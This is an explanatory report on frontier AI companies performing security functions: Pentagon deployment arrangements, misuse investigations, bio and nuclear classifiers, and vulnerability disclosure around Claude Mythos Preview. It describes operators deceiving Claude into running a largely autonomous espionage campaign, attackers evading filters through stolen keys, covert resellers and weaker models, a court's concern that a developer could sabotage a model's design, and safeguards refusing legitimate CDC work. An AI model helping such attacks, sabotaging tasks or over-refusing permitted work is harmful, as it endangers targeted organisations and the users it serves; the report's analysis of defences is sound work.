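# AI companies as security actors and the states that depend on them

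## What is a security function, and how did companies come to share it?

A frontier AI developer trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. There are only a handful, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They sell mostly to businesses and private users, but governments now also buy from them for intelligence, military and office work. The developers also do protective work themselves. They look for foreign hackers among their users, search for flaws in software that whole countries rely on, and decide who may use a model that could do great damage if misused. A government depends on a developer when it could not replace that developer quickly without losing capability.

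A security function is a task that protects a state or its people from attack, espionage or mass harm, whoever carries it out. Examples include intelligence, defence and stopping the spread of nuclear or biological weapons. The term is broader than "national security system", the nearest category in US procurement law. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, gives the statutory examples of such systems: information systems for intelligence activities, for the command of military forces, or for equipment that forms part of a weapon. A company that finds a foreign hacking group among its customers and closes the accounts is performing a security function, even if it operates no such system.

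### Supplier, performer, rule-maker

A company can supply a tool that a government uses for a security task, perform the task itself, or set the rules for how anyone performs it. Companies have done all three in the war in Ukraine. *What Happens When Tech Bros Run National Security* (Farrell and Newman, 2023) describes how Elon Musk's company SpaceX became a supplier, as Ukrainian commanders came to rely on its Starlink satellite network to talk to their troops and steer drones. Microsoft performed a security task itself by watching Ukrainian networks for Russian cyber-weapons, countering them, and passing what it learned to the US and its European allies. SpaceX went from supplying a tool to setting rules for its use when Musk refused to provide Starlink access for an attempted Ukrainian drone attack on Russia's fleet, and the drones washed up on shore.

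Some companies' rules are much easier to enforce than others. Musk could enforce his by withholding a signal. An AI developer usually starts with a usage policy, which states what its models may and may not do for a customer. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

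### The monopoly that never quite existed

States shared security functions with private actors long before AI companies existed. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly over the legitimate use of force. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) discusses that definition alongside the British East India Company, which by the 19th century had a private army and a structure of government, and collected taxes. *Non-State Entities and National Security*, by the lawyer David Kris (2026), gives the example of privateers in the American Revolution, which were private ships with government licences, called letters of marque, to attack and seize enemy vessels.

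Privateers fought under government licences, so they are consistent with Weber's claim, which concerned who may declare force legitimate. They contradict the looser idea that states once did all security work themselves. The East India Company is harder to reconcile with Weber's claim because it ruled territory as well as fighting for it, although it did so under a royal charter.

The US government came closest to being in command of security in the mid-20th century, but even then private firms made the weapons, and the government's control took the form of authority over them. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts how US planners dictated the terms on which industry produced military equipment during the Second World War, even allocating scarce materials and setting prices and wages. The Defense Production Act of 1950 then gave the government legal power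 to command private resources for compelling national interests. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, was a regulated monopoly, and Kris observes that companies in its position often had little choice but to do what the state wanted.

That authority weakened in stages. The government was outsourcing the development of defence technology by the end of the 1970s, and did so faster in the 1980s and 1990s. According to Toh and Mullins, it gave up its own capacity to produce weapons, maintain systems and even manage its purchases because it believed commercial competition would bring cheaper and quicker innovation. When budgets fell after the Cold War, the defence industry merged into a few dominant firms, competition dwindled, and costs did not fall. Communications networks also passed into private hands, at a time when nobody expected them to matter in armed conflict. The internet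 grew out of Pentagon spending, and Farrell and Newman describe how the government turned it over to a non-profit corporation dominated by private interests, while allied states privatised their telephone companies and consortiums of for-profit firms laid most of the undersea cables.

In both of these histories, governments gave away something they had, which explains the cables and the maintenance depots better than it explains AI. Companies built the large language models themselves, mainly for civilian markets, and no government is known to have had a comparable programme to give away.

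### Technology, data and talent

Kris, who once headed the US Justice Department's national security division, explains cases like this by arguing that "non-state entities" now have better access than states to the technology, data and people on which defence and intelligence rely. He uses the term for universities and individuals as well as corporations.

Kris says that government had a key role in developing microelectronics, radar, satellite navigation and the internet in the last century, but that companies now often lead in cloud computing, advanced semiconductors, biometrics, autonomous systems and probably quantum computing. Data moved into private hands because "free" online services make their money by collecting personal information, which brokers then combine and sell. Far more data is available on this market than US intelligence agencies could lawfully collect by other means.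 Large technology companies also see more of what happens online than some government agencies do. Kris dates this to 2002, when Bill Gates sent an email that turned Microsoft towards security, and he says that companies are now routinely the first to find a cyberthreat, contain it and name the attacker. Private employers also offer better working conditions and have drawn leading experts in signals intelligence, satellite imagery and translation. In 2024 the US director of national intelligence conceded that the private sector had skills and knowledge "that we don't have access to in the government".

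Kris relies mostly on official statements and well-known cases, so the direction of the shift is clearer than its size. He also says the point "can be overstated". Companies were sometimes ahead in the past too, as when DuPont invented the Teflon used in the Apollo programme. The lead in vaccine development has moved back and forth between governments and companies since the Second World War. He wrote in April 2026 that states "are probably still preeminent in cryptography", the mathematics that keeps messages and transactions secret.

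Two Anthropic papers published since April bear directly on that last exception. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, presented two attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected systems in actual use. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), published in October, addressed a historical question. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that both makes and breaks codes, had supplied certain starting numbers for a signature standard adopted in 2000 without explaining where they came from, and outsiders had worried about them ever since. According to the paper, the model traced the numbers to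 timestamps, which settled the worry and required no one to take any action.

On December 2 the NSA called for an immediate move to newer encryption. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the call followed private warnings from frontier AI companies. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Both companies still brought the conversion of their own systems forward by years, to the first half of 2027.

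Kris's "probably" looks weaker now that two companies have made discoveries in the field where he thought states were strongest, and a government has acted on them. It is not refuted, because the public record does not show what the NSA knew, and an agency that already knew of such a flaw would have had strong reason to keep quiet. The companies performed the task here, but they shared the rule-making with the government. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and everyone is now moving to the government's own standards.

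### How a model reaches a government

Kris also sees a move "from selling to leasing, from materiel to subscriptions". An army owns the tanks it buys, and the manufacturer has no part in where they drive, but when an army subscribes to a cloud service, the supplier works inside its operations every day. Kris argues that this makes it harder for the supplier to disclaim responsibility for what the customer does, and so increases the pressure on it to set conditions. Toh and Mullins argue that the military has limited capacity to control or oversee the systems that guide its decisions, because it is largely "renting access" to commercial AI.

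How far this holds for an AI model depends on how the model is delivered. Usually, the developer runs the model on computers it controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can then screen requests as they arrive, swap one model for another, or close an account. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect what Anthropic considers harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. These safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic had to work with outside partners and the government to fix this.

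Governments often buy through an intermediary instead, commonly a cloud company that rents out computing power from its data centres and offers models from several developers. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through such partner platforms since March 2025. A cloud arrangement can still leave the developer a good deal of control. OpenAI has published its own account of its Pentagon contract, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Pentagon has used that name since September 2025). It describes a cloud-only deployment with safeguards that OpenAI itself runs, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses) that the company can update. OpenAI says it does not put its models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field, where they might steer an autonomous weapon. It also says the whole arrangement lets it verify independently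 that nobody crosses its limits.

The remaining possibility is a copy inside a classified network. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Evidence before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which the government did not rebut, indicates that Anthropic's role in Pentagon systems ends when it hands over the model. It cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to them. The copy does not change by itself, so to improve it Anthropic must train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then test before anyone may use it in operations.

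These routes overlap, since cloud companies also run data centres for secret work. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to deploy AI on its classified networks. An outsider cannot tell from the word "classified" alone who operates the safeguards. It is important to ask that about any such deal, and to ask who can change the model.

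A static copy fits Kris's picture of leasing poorly, and in daily use it is closer to the tank. But models date within months, and only the developer can supply a successor, so the state soon depends on the developer again. The developer also shapes the model before handing it over, which worried the federal appeals court in Washington. In September 2026 that court let the Pentagon keep one of its two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, a finding that allows the government to exclude a supplier from national security systems. As Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform certain national security tasks. A month earlier, the California court reviewing the parallel designation had found no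 articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Both courts were considering the developer's influence over a model during training, which remains however the model is delivered.

### Why a developer can afford to refuse

Makers of missiles and warships rarely tell the Pentagon how to use them, which Kris attributes to commercial incentives. Traditional defence contractors earn their money from the US government and from foreign militaries that it approves, so a dispute with Washington threatens nearly their whole market. (Boeing, which also sells airliners, is a partial exception.) Companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, depend on civilian and foreign customers for revenue and growth, so they can more easily risk displeasing a defence ministry. Cooperation may even harm them. In 2018, employee protests led Google to leave Project Maven,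 a Pentagon programme for military AI. Kris also notes that regulation is now narrower than in AT&T's day, even during armed conflicts, and that public support for security work is less reliable.

Kris gives no revenue figures, but the record of Anthropic's lawsuit indicates the scale. The company's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most about $100 million a year on average. Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the government's full set of measures against it, which barred defence contractors from any business with the company, could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be about twenty times the agreement's yearly value. The forecast is a litigant's own and includes business with contractors and federal agencies, so it does not measure the civilian share.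 But it does suggest that Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon's direct business.

It also shows that such a company is exposed through its other customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, many of them afraid of being associated with the company. A government that cannot do much harm by withdrawing its own orders can try to frighten away other customers, and a developer that earns more from civilian customers has more to lose. Companies that are free to refuse a government also may not do so. The eight firms in the May announcement agreed to provide their models for "lawful operational use". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic's representatives in February that his department had "many other vendors to choose from".

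## How do AI companies police the use of their models?

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can look for customers who break its usage policy and cut them off. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have teams that do this, and their work has come to resemble counter-intelligence. The investigators look for foreign spies, criminals and weapons designers among a very large number of ordinary users, try to identify them, and report some of them to governments. They enforce the company's own terms of service, even when the conduct may also be a crime.

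### From a flagged request to a public report

Software does the first screening. Google relies on classifiers, protections inside the model and closing malicious accounts to police the use of its Gemini models. Anthropic uses similar layers. Classifiers work best when a single request reveals malicious intent. A long hostile project may contain no such request, because it breaks down into small tasks that each look ordinary.

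Human investigators therefore look at whole accounts, and at groups of accounts that seem to belong together. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine accounts that the company linked to a Russian freelance team writing software for a swarm of armed drones. Eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work.

A tip can also start an investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a tip from WhatsApp led the company to a fraud ring in Cambodia. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards found some of these accounts and its investigators found others.

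The next step is attribution, or deciding who is behind the accounts. Anthropic linked Russia to an espionage operation aimed at more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. One operator spoke Russian, the methods and targets fitted Russian state interests, and the findings matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments connect with Russian foreign intelligence. In another case, investigators identified two operators as undergraduates at a university in the Chinese province of Hunan. Attribution sometimes fails, as when Anthropic could not say which organisation was behind an account that drafted specifications for a Chinese anti-torpedo weapon.

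Attackers are also getting harder to identify. Investigators used to treat skill as a sign of state backing, but Anthropic no longer considers it reliable, because AI lets one person run campaigns that recently needed a trained team. Attackers also steal API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the model, so their activity appears under the victim's name. One political hacker worked for a month using only stolen keys.

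When investigators are confident enough, they ban the accounts. They also warn victims, other AI companies and government authorities where they think it appropriate. In its weapons cases, Anthropic calls an operation "disrupted" once it has banned every account it could link to the people behind it. Those people may still carry on, and one operator who lost access in May 2026 was back within days.

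The last step is publication, and the company decides what to include. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. The report is therefore good evidence that these kinds of misuse happen, but not of how common they are.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Such an agent can run commands and operate other software as well as write text. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group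 got into "a handful" of them.

People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as going from scouting a network to attacking it, or deciding which stolen data to keep. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and believed this was the first documented attack to run at scale largely without human intervention. In one typical sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operators got Claude to cooperate by lying about who they were and what the work was for. The deception worked until the persistent activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

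The investigation took ten days. Staff banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. They used Claude itself to sort through the huge amount of data, and afterwards improved the classifiers that detect cyberattacks.

The evidence is strongest on automation. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several every second, which is faster than any human operator works. The figure of 80 to 90 percent is less certain, because Anthropic does not explain what it counted as a unit of work. The number of successful break-ins needed separate checking, because Claude's reports often included passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public information. Anthropic regarded these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They also mean that the model's logs alone do not prove what the group achieved.

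The attribution is the weakest part. Anthropic stated as fact that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but gave no grounds. (Its September 2026 report called the same campaign "suspected state-sponsored".) The company also named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, which outside security specialists could have compared with their own records. The claim that China was responsible therefore rests on Anthropic's word, though the company may have had good reasons to withhold this information, such as protecting victims or a continuing inquiry.

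Anthropic has since disclosed more. The September 2026 report includes indicators for several of the hacking groups. Microsoft's own account, published in July 2026, also supports one part of the Russian case. It describes the same technique, in which the attackers reached their targets through hotel wireless networks.

### What each company can see

By September 2026, Anthropic had found every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, using the method of the 2025 campaign. In most of the operations it described, AI carried out or coordinated the attack.

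Google reached a similar conclusion that month from different evidence. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported Google's finding that criminals and state-backed groups increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks. Google is well placed to judge because it owns Mandiant, a firm that organisations call in after a break-in. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on Mandiant's cases as well as activity in Gemini, so Google sees some attacks whichever model the attacker used. In May Google also announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks finding it early may have prevented this.

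The newest edition, which Google Threat Intelligence Group published on November 16, covers the misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) highlights its most striking case, an attack system that exploited flaws with no human involved. In the 2025 campaign, a person still approved that step. But the flaws in Google's case already had patches, so the system threatened only organisations that had not installed them.

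OpenAI's recent reports deal more with deception. The October report, described in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), covered a fake research centre that Russian operatives set up in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They recruited local people who apparently had no idea whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published was these employees' own research, so an investigator who looked only at ChatGPT conversations would have missed a large part of the operation.

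In June OpenAI banned two clusters of accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes how one cluster produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher household electricity bills. The finding may well be right, but OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has a stake in that argument. A government agency that exposed a foreign campaign would also have interests, but usually not a commercial interest in the subject of the propaganda.

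Besides policing the use of its own products, Google has begun to act against attackers more directly. Kris describes a new cyber disruption unit which, in Google's words, is to "actively shape the outcome of adversary behaviors". Google justified the unit by saying that it can see things government agencies sometimes cannot. It also said the unit would be defensive, in line with what the US national cyber director was saying at the time. The word "defensive" matters legally because a company may close a customer's account whenever its terms allow, but US law generally forbids it to break into somebody else's computer, even an attacker's. The government wants companies to do more within those legal limits, and its cybersecurity strategy promises them incentives to identify and disrupt hostile networks.

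### Biological research and the problem of intent

Developers treat weapons of mass destruction differently from hacking because a single failure could be catastrophic. They test how much a new model could help someone make such a weapon, and they set a capability threshold above which the model needs stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic, tests showed that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the point where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic therefore designed their filters mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. It can no longer give that assurance for its 2026 models. It released Claude Fable 5 with filters that cover a wide range of biological research, including work with peaceful uses.

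Anthropic acted without proof that the newer models were dangerous, because it could not show that they were safe. It accepted that some legitimate scientists would have their questions blocked.

Five cases in the September report illustrate how the filters perform. Anthropic says it is, as far as it knows, the first company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its products for biological weapons. In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts,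 helped take down the network behind them and informed other AI companies and the authorities. The operator returned within days and then arranged for a more permissive model to handle the questions that Claude would refuse.

The second case is the best evidence that filters work. A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this subject on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these models provided mostly clerical help, though the exchanges ran to thousands of messages.

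In the other three cases, the filters hardly intervened. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The aim was to weaken a virus, which is legitimate, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases involved toxins that can be used as medicines or poisons. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep known mass-casualty weapons away from novices, not to restrict experts working on new compounds.

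No adjustment of the filter would solve this, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher may ask the same question word for word, differing only in who they are and why they are asking. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for users whose identity and institution it has checked, and it says that other developers have taken similar steps. A company that does this is deciding which of the world's laboratories may use a powerful research tool, the same kind of decision governments make when they license exports.

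Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names, their countries and the agents they studied. The National (2026) quoted an X user, not an expert, who complained that the company was again saying things "that cannot be verified". The complaint is accurate for the biological cases, but exposing working scientists on suspicion would have been worse. It would help if an organization with access to the details could check them in confidence. Anthropic shared findings from the first case with government authorities, but none has published a view of them.

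### A nuclear filter built with the government

Much biological knowledge is public, but a company would need secret knowledge to recognise some of the dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Anthropic admitted this when it announced a nuclear classifier in August 2025. In a passage that appeared in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), it called the evaluation of nuclear risks "challenging for a private company acting alone". Its partner on the classifier was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the two had already spent more than a year looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings.

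According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the NNSA put together a list of indicators that a conversation about nuclear matters is heading towards weapons, and the developers based the classifier on that list. They tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts, and NNSA staff checked whether it had judged them correctly. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company used artificial prompts rather than real conversations to protect its users' privacy.

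The government knew what a dangerous question looks like, and Anthropic had the users, their traffic and the means to screen it. The arrangement let them combine these while revealing little to each other. A company can use a list of warning signs to recognise a suspicious question without knowing the secret answer, and officials can test a filter with artificial prompts without reading anybody's chats.

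In preliminary testing the classifier sorted conversations with 96 percent accuracy, which would mean about a dozen mistakes on 300 prompts. An accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake, dangerous conversations that the classifier misses and harmless ones that it flags. In real use, false alarms can easily outnumber true ones. If the classifier wrongly flagged only one harmless nuclear conversation in a hundred, a million such conversations with students, engineers and historians would produce about 10,000 false alarms, probably far more than the number of people trying to build a bomb. Someone has to review the flagged conversations, or the company has to block them all.

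Anthropic has deployed the nuclear classifier on Claude traffic and says that early data suggest it works well on real conversations. It also promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, so that others could build similar filters with the NNSA. Those filters would be very useful, because the one on Claude can't stop a user who switches to another company's model.

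### Where the policing stops

Banning a user cuts off access to a model but does not remove what the user has already made with it. For example, according to Anthropic, a group of engineers in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Governments and United Nations panels have usually learned about such programmes later, from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic could follow this one during development, although it saw only the work that went through Claude. By the time it banned the accounts, the engineers had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

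Developers never get a full view of some users. The researchers on the covert biology platform, for example, kept reaching Claude after the bans through services that keep no record of what passes through them. Other users spread their work around, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that hostile activity seldom stays on one platform and does not always stay with one AI model. Developers try to compensate by sharing findings, as WhatsApp did with OpenAI, but every exchange depends on someone first noticing something and choosing to share it.

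Companies occasionally see requests from people who are not their customers. Anthropic found that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had been secretly forwarding some of their users' requests to Claude and collecting the answers to train their own models. The forwarded material included working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance data on a single person in Chengdu, the latter from a user who Anthropic thinks was probably connected with the Chinese military. Anthropic had accidentally received material that an intelligence agency might spend years trying to obtain.

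Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its maker can then neither monitor how people use it nor take it back. One of the China-based users in Anthropic's weapons cases, who was building software to plan attacks on air defences, already ran a private model alongside Claude. Generous, Cook and Pruet wrote in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that preventing access to dangerous insights from AI "seems impossible at the moment" because safeguards are brittle, open models are not far behind commercial ones, and the United States cannot control what other countries release. All three have ties to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which belongs to the NNSA, the agency that helped build the nuclear classifier.

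Their first reason now looks too broad, since in the bird flu case the filters pushed a determined researcher onto much weaker models. The second reason determines how long a refusal remains effective. If open models trailed the best closed ones by half a year, for example, a hacker refused in December could download an equally capable model by the following summer. Releasing a dangerous model only to chosen users has the same limit. Even a delay that short is valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems.

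Attackers can download attack software as well as models. The 2025 campaign needed custom software to divide the work among copies of Claude and track the results, and Anthropic reports that publicly available attack frameworks now do much of this. Developers have no way to catch someone who runs an open model on their own computer. Other attackers buy access to commercial models from illicit resellers, who depend on stolen keys and false accounts. Developers can hope to catch these resellers, and the September report describes Anthropic's attempts, which have had mixed results.

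## Who controls AI that finds security flaws?

A head start helps defenders only if they hear about a flaw before attackers find it, so somebody has to decide whom to tell and when. Governments have long faced this decision over zero-days. An intelligence agency that finds one can tell the software's maker, which will fix it for every user, including foreign spies and criminals. Or the agency can keep quiet and use the flaw to break into other people's computers, which leaves its own country's computers open to anyone else who finds it. AI developers now find zero-days in large numbers, so they now make some of these decisions.

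### How the US government decides

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" is Washington's word for the interests an agency has at stake. The first Trump administration published the charter for the process, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, in November 2017. The charter favours disclosure by default, so the government should tell the maker unless it has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

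The process starts when an agency submits a flaw and recommends disclosing or restricting it. The law firm Wiley describes the next steps in *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. The National Security Council manages a consultation, and other interested agencies have five business days to state their positions. An Equities Review Board then ratifies the recommendation or votes on it. If the board chooses disclosure, the government notifies the product's maker within seven business days "when possible", according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017).

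International Business Times' *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* lists the agencies involved: the NSA, the CIA, the FBI, the Pentagon, the office of the director of national intelligence, the White House and its budget office, and the departments of State, Commerce, Treasury, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security. Companies do not take part, including the company whose product has the flaw.

In the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent*, Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, wrote that the board weighs the needs of defence, the flaw's value for intelligence and police work, the effect on business, and relations with other countries. He argued that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because adversaries would keep collecting their own. He also thought American disclosures were unlikely to lead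 to fixes for the flaws adversaries were using. That argument depends on different searchers finding different flaws. It gets weaker if several countries and companies run similar AI models over the same software, because they are then more likely to find the same flaws.

The board also has options between telling the maker about a flaw and telling nobody. It can issue protective advice without revealing the flaw, secretly inform allied governments, limit how US agencies use the flaw, or inform the maker indirectly. The board must regularly reconsider any decision to withhold a flaw from its maker, and the NSA, as the board's secretariat, must publish an annual report.

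All this rests on executive policy. A critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) pointed out any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". Outsiders also have little way to check how the government applies it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, considers the process tilted towards secrecy despite its stated presumption of disclosure. He recalls Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in what was then the most popular encryption software. Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and used it. The NSA denied this.

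### Claude Mythos Preview

An AI company that finds a flaw can decide whether to tell the maker, whether to tell a government, and how long to wait before publishing. It has less reason than the NSA to keep the flaw secret, since it has no lawful way to break into foreign networks. But because it controls the model that found the flaw, it also decides who else may use it to look for flaws, a decision the VEP was never designed for.

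Anthropic made that decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the weaknesses in HAWK and in a reduced version of AES. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing* mentions a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program. The model could also write working exploits.

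Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, not a specialised hacking tool. Anthropic attributed the model's strength in cybersecurity to its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. A developer would probably find it hard to remove the cybersecurity skill without damaging that broader ability. Other developers who improve their models at ordinary programming are likely to produce the same capability, even if they do not want it.

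Anthropic therefore withheld the model from general release and set up Project Glasswing. The company reasoned that the model could help attackers exploit software or help defenders repair it, and that defenders should have access first. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary, because the software industry needed time to prepare before other models caught up, which he expected to happen soon.

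According to the website Anti-Abuse, the launch partners were the cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorgan Chase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. They received the model as a "gated research preview" for defensive work. The price was $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and another $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. The credits pay for Anthropic's own product at its own prices, so they probably cost the company much less than $100 million.

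Everyone else could read about the model but not use it. Anthropic published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published one for a model it was not selling commercially.

The figure of "thousands" counts flaws discovered. A discovery protects nobody until the maker writes a patch and users install it, so the number of flaws repaired and the time the repairs took would better measure whether the restriction worked. Large companies can assign engineers to repairs, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software may struggle with a sudden pile of reports. The $4 million was meant for that problem, and it is small compared with the credits.

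All of the launch partners are based in the United States, and none is a government. Foreign users still benefit when Apple or Microsoft fixes a product they use. But a European bank or an Asian power company could not use Glasswing to search its own software for flaws on the same terms as JPMorgan. In the VEP, the State Department's role is to raise the interests of other countries. Anthropic said that governments had an essential role in this work, but it chose the partners itself.

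### The objection that nobody else could decide

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, published later in April, accepts that Anthropic's choices appear reasonable but objects that they were left to Anthropic. No regulator had the authority to demand the restriction, and no government could have stopped the company from selling the model to everyone.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks from their models, including risks to public security, but does not specify by how much or how to measure the reduction. Enforcement of those provisions was not due to begin until August 2026. California's law, in force since January, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to disclose what their models can do but do not let regulators halt a release.

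Just Security proposes that a regulator should be able to test a model before its developer makes it broadly available, and hold it back if the risks are unacceptable. The developer could still train and refine the model. This power would have changed nothing in April, because Anthropic did not want a broad release. It would matter for the next developer, who might decide to sell the same capabilities or publish the weights.

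A power to pause releases also would not settle who gets access to a restricted model, which Anthropic had to decide. A regulator could approve the decision to hold back Mythos Preview and still have no say over whether a foreign hospital network should get it before an American bank.

A restriction also works only if the company can enforce it. Within weeks of the launch, unauthorised users had reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview and other Anthropic models.

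### The pause of November 2026

By November, Anthropic was holding back models for a different reason than in April, when the software industry had needed time to repair its products. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. It had found that its misuse classifiers did not meet the standard that more capable models required, and it would wait until it had improved them.

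Amodei announced the release pause in the same essay as a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports him saying that no specific incident had prompted the training delay. The release pause has no minimum length and instead lasts until Anthropic judges that it has met a condition.

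CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. That should make it harder for the company to overstate how well its filters work. But this access does not let the evaluators veto the company's decision to resume releases.

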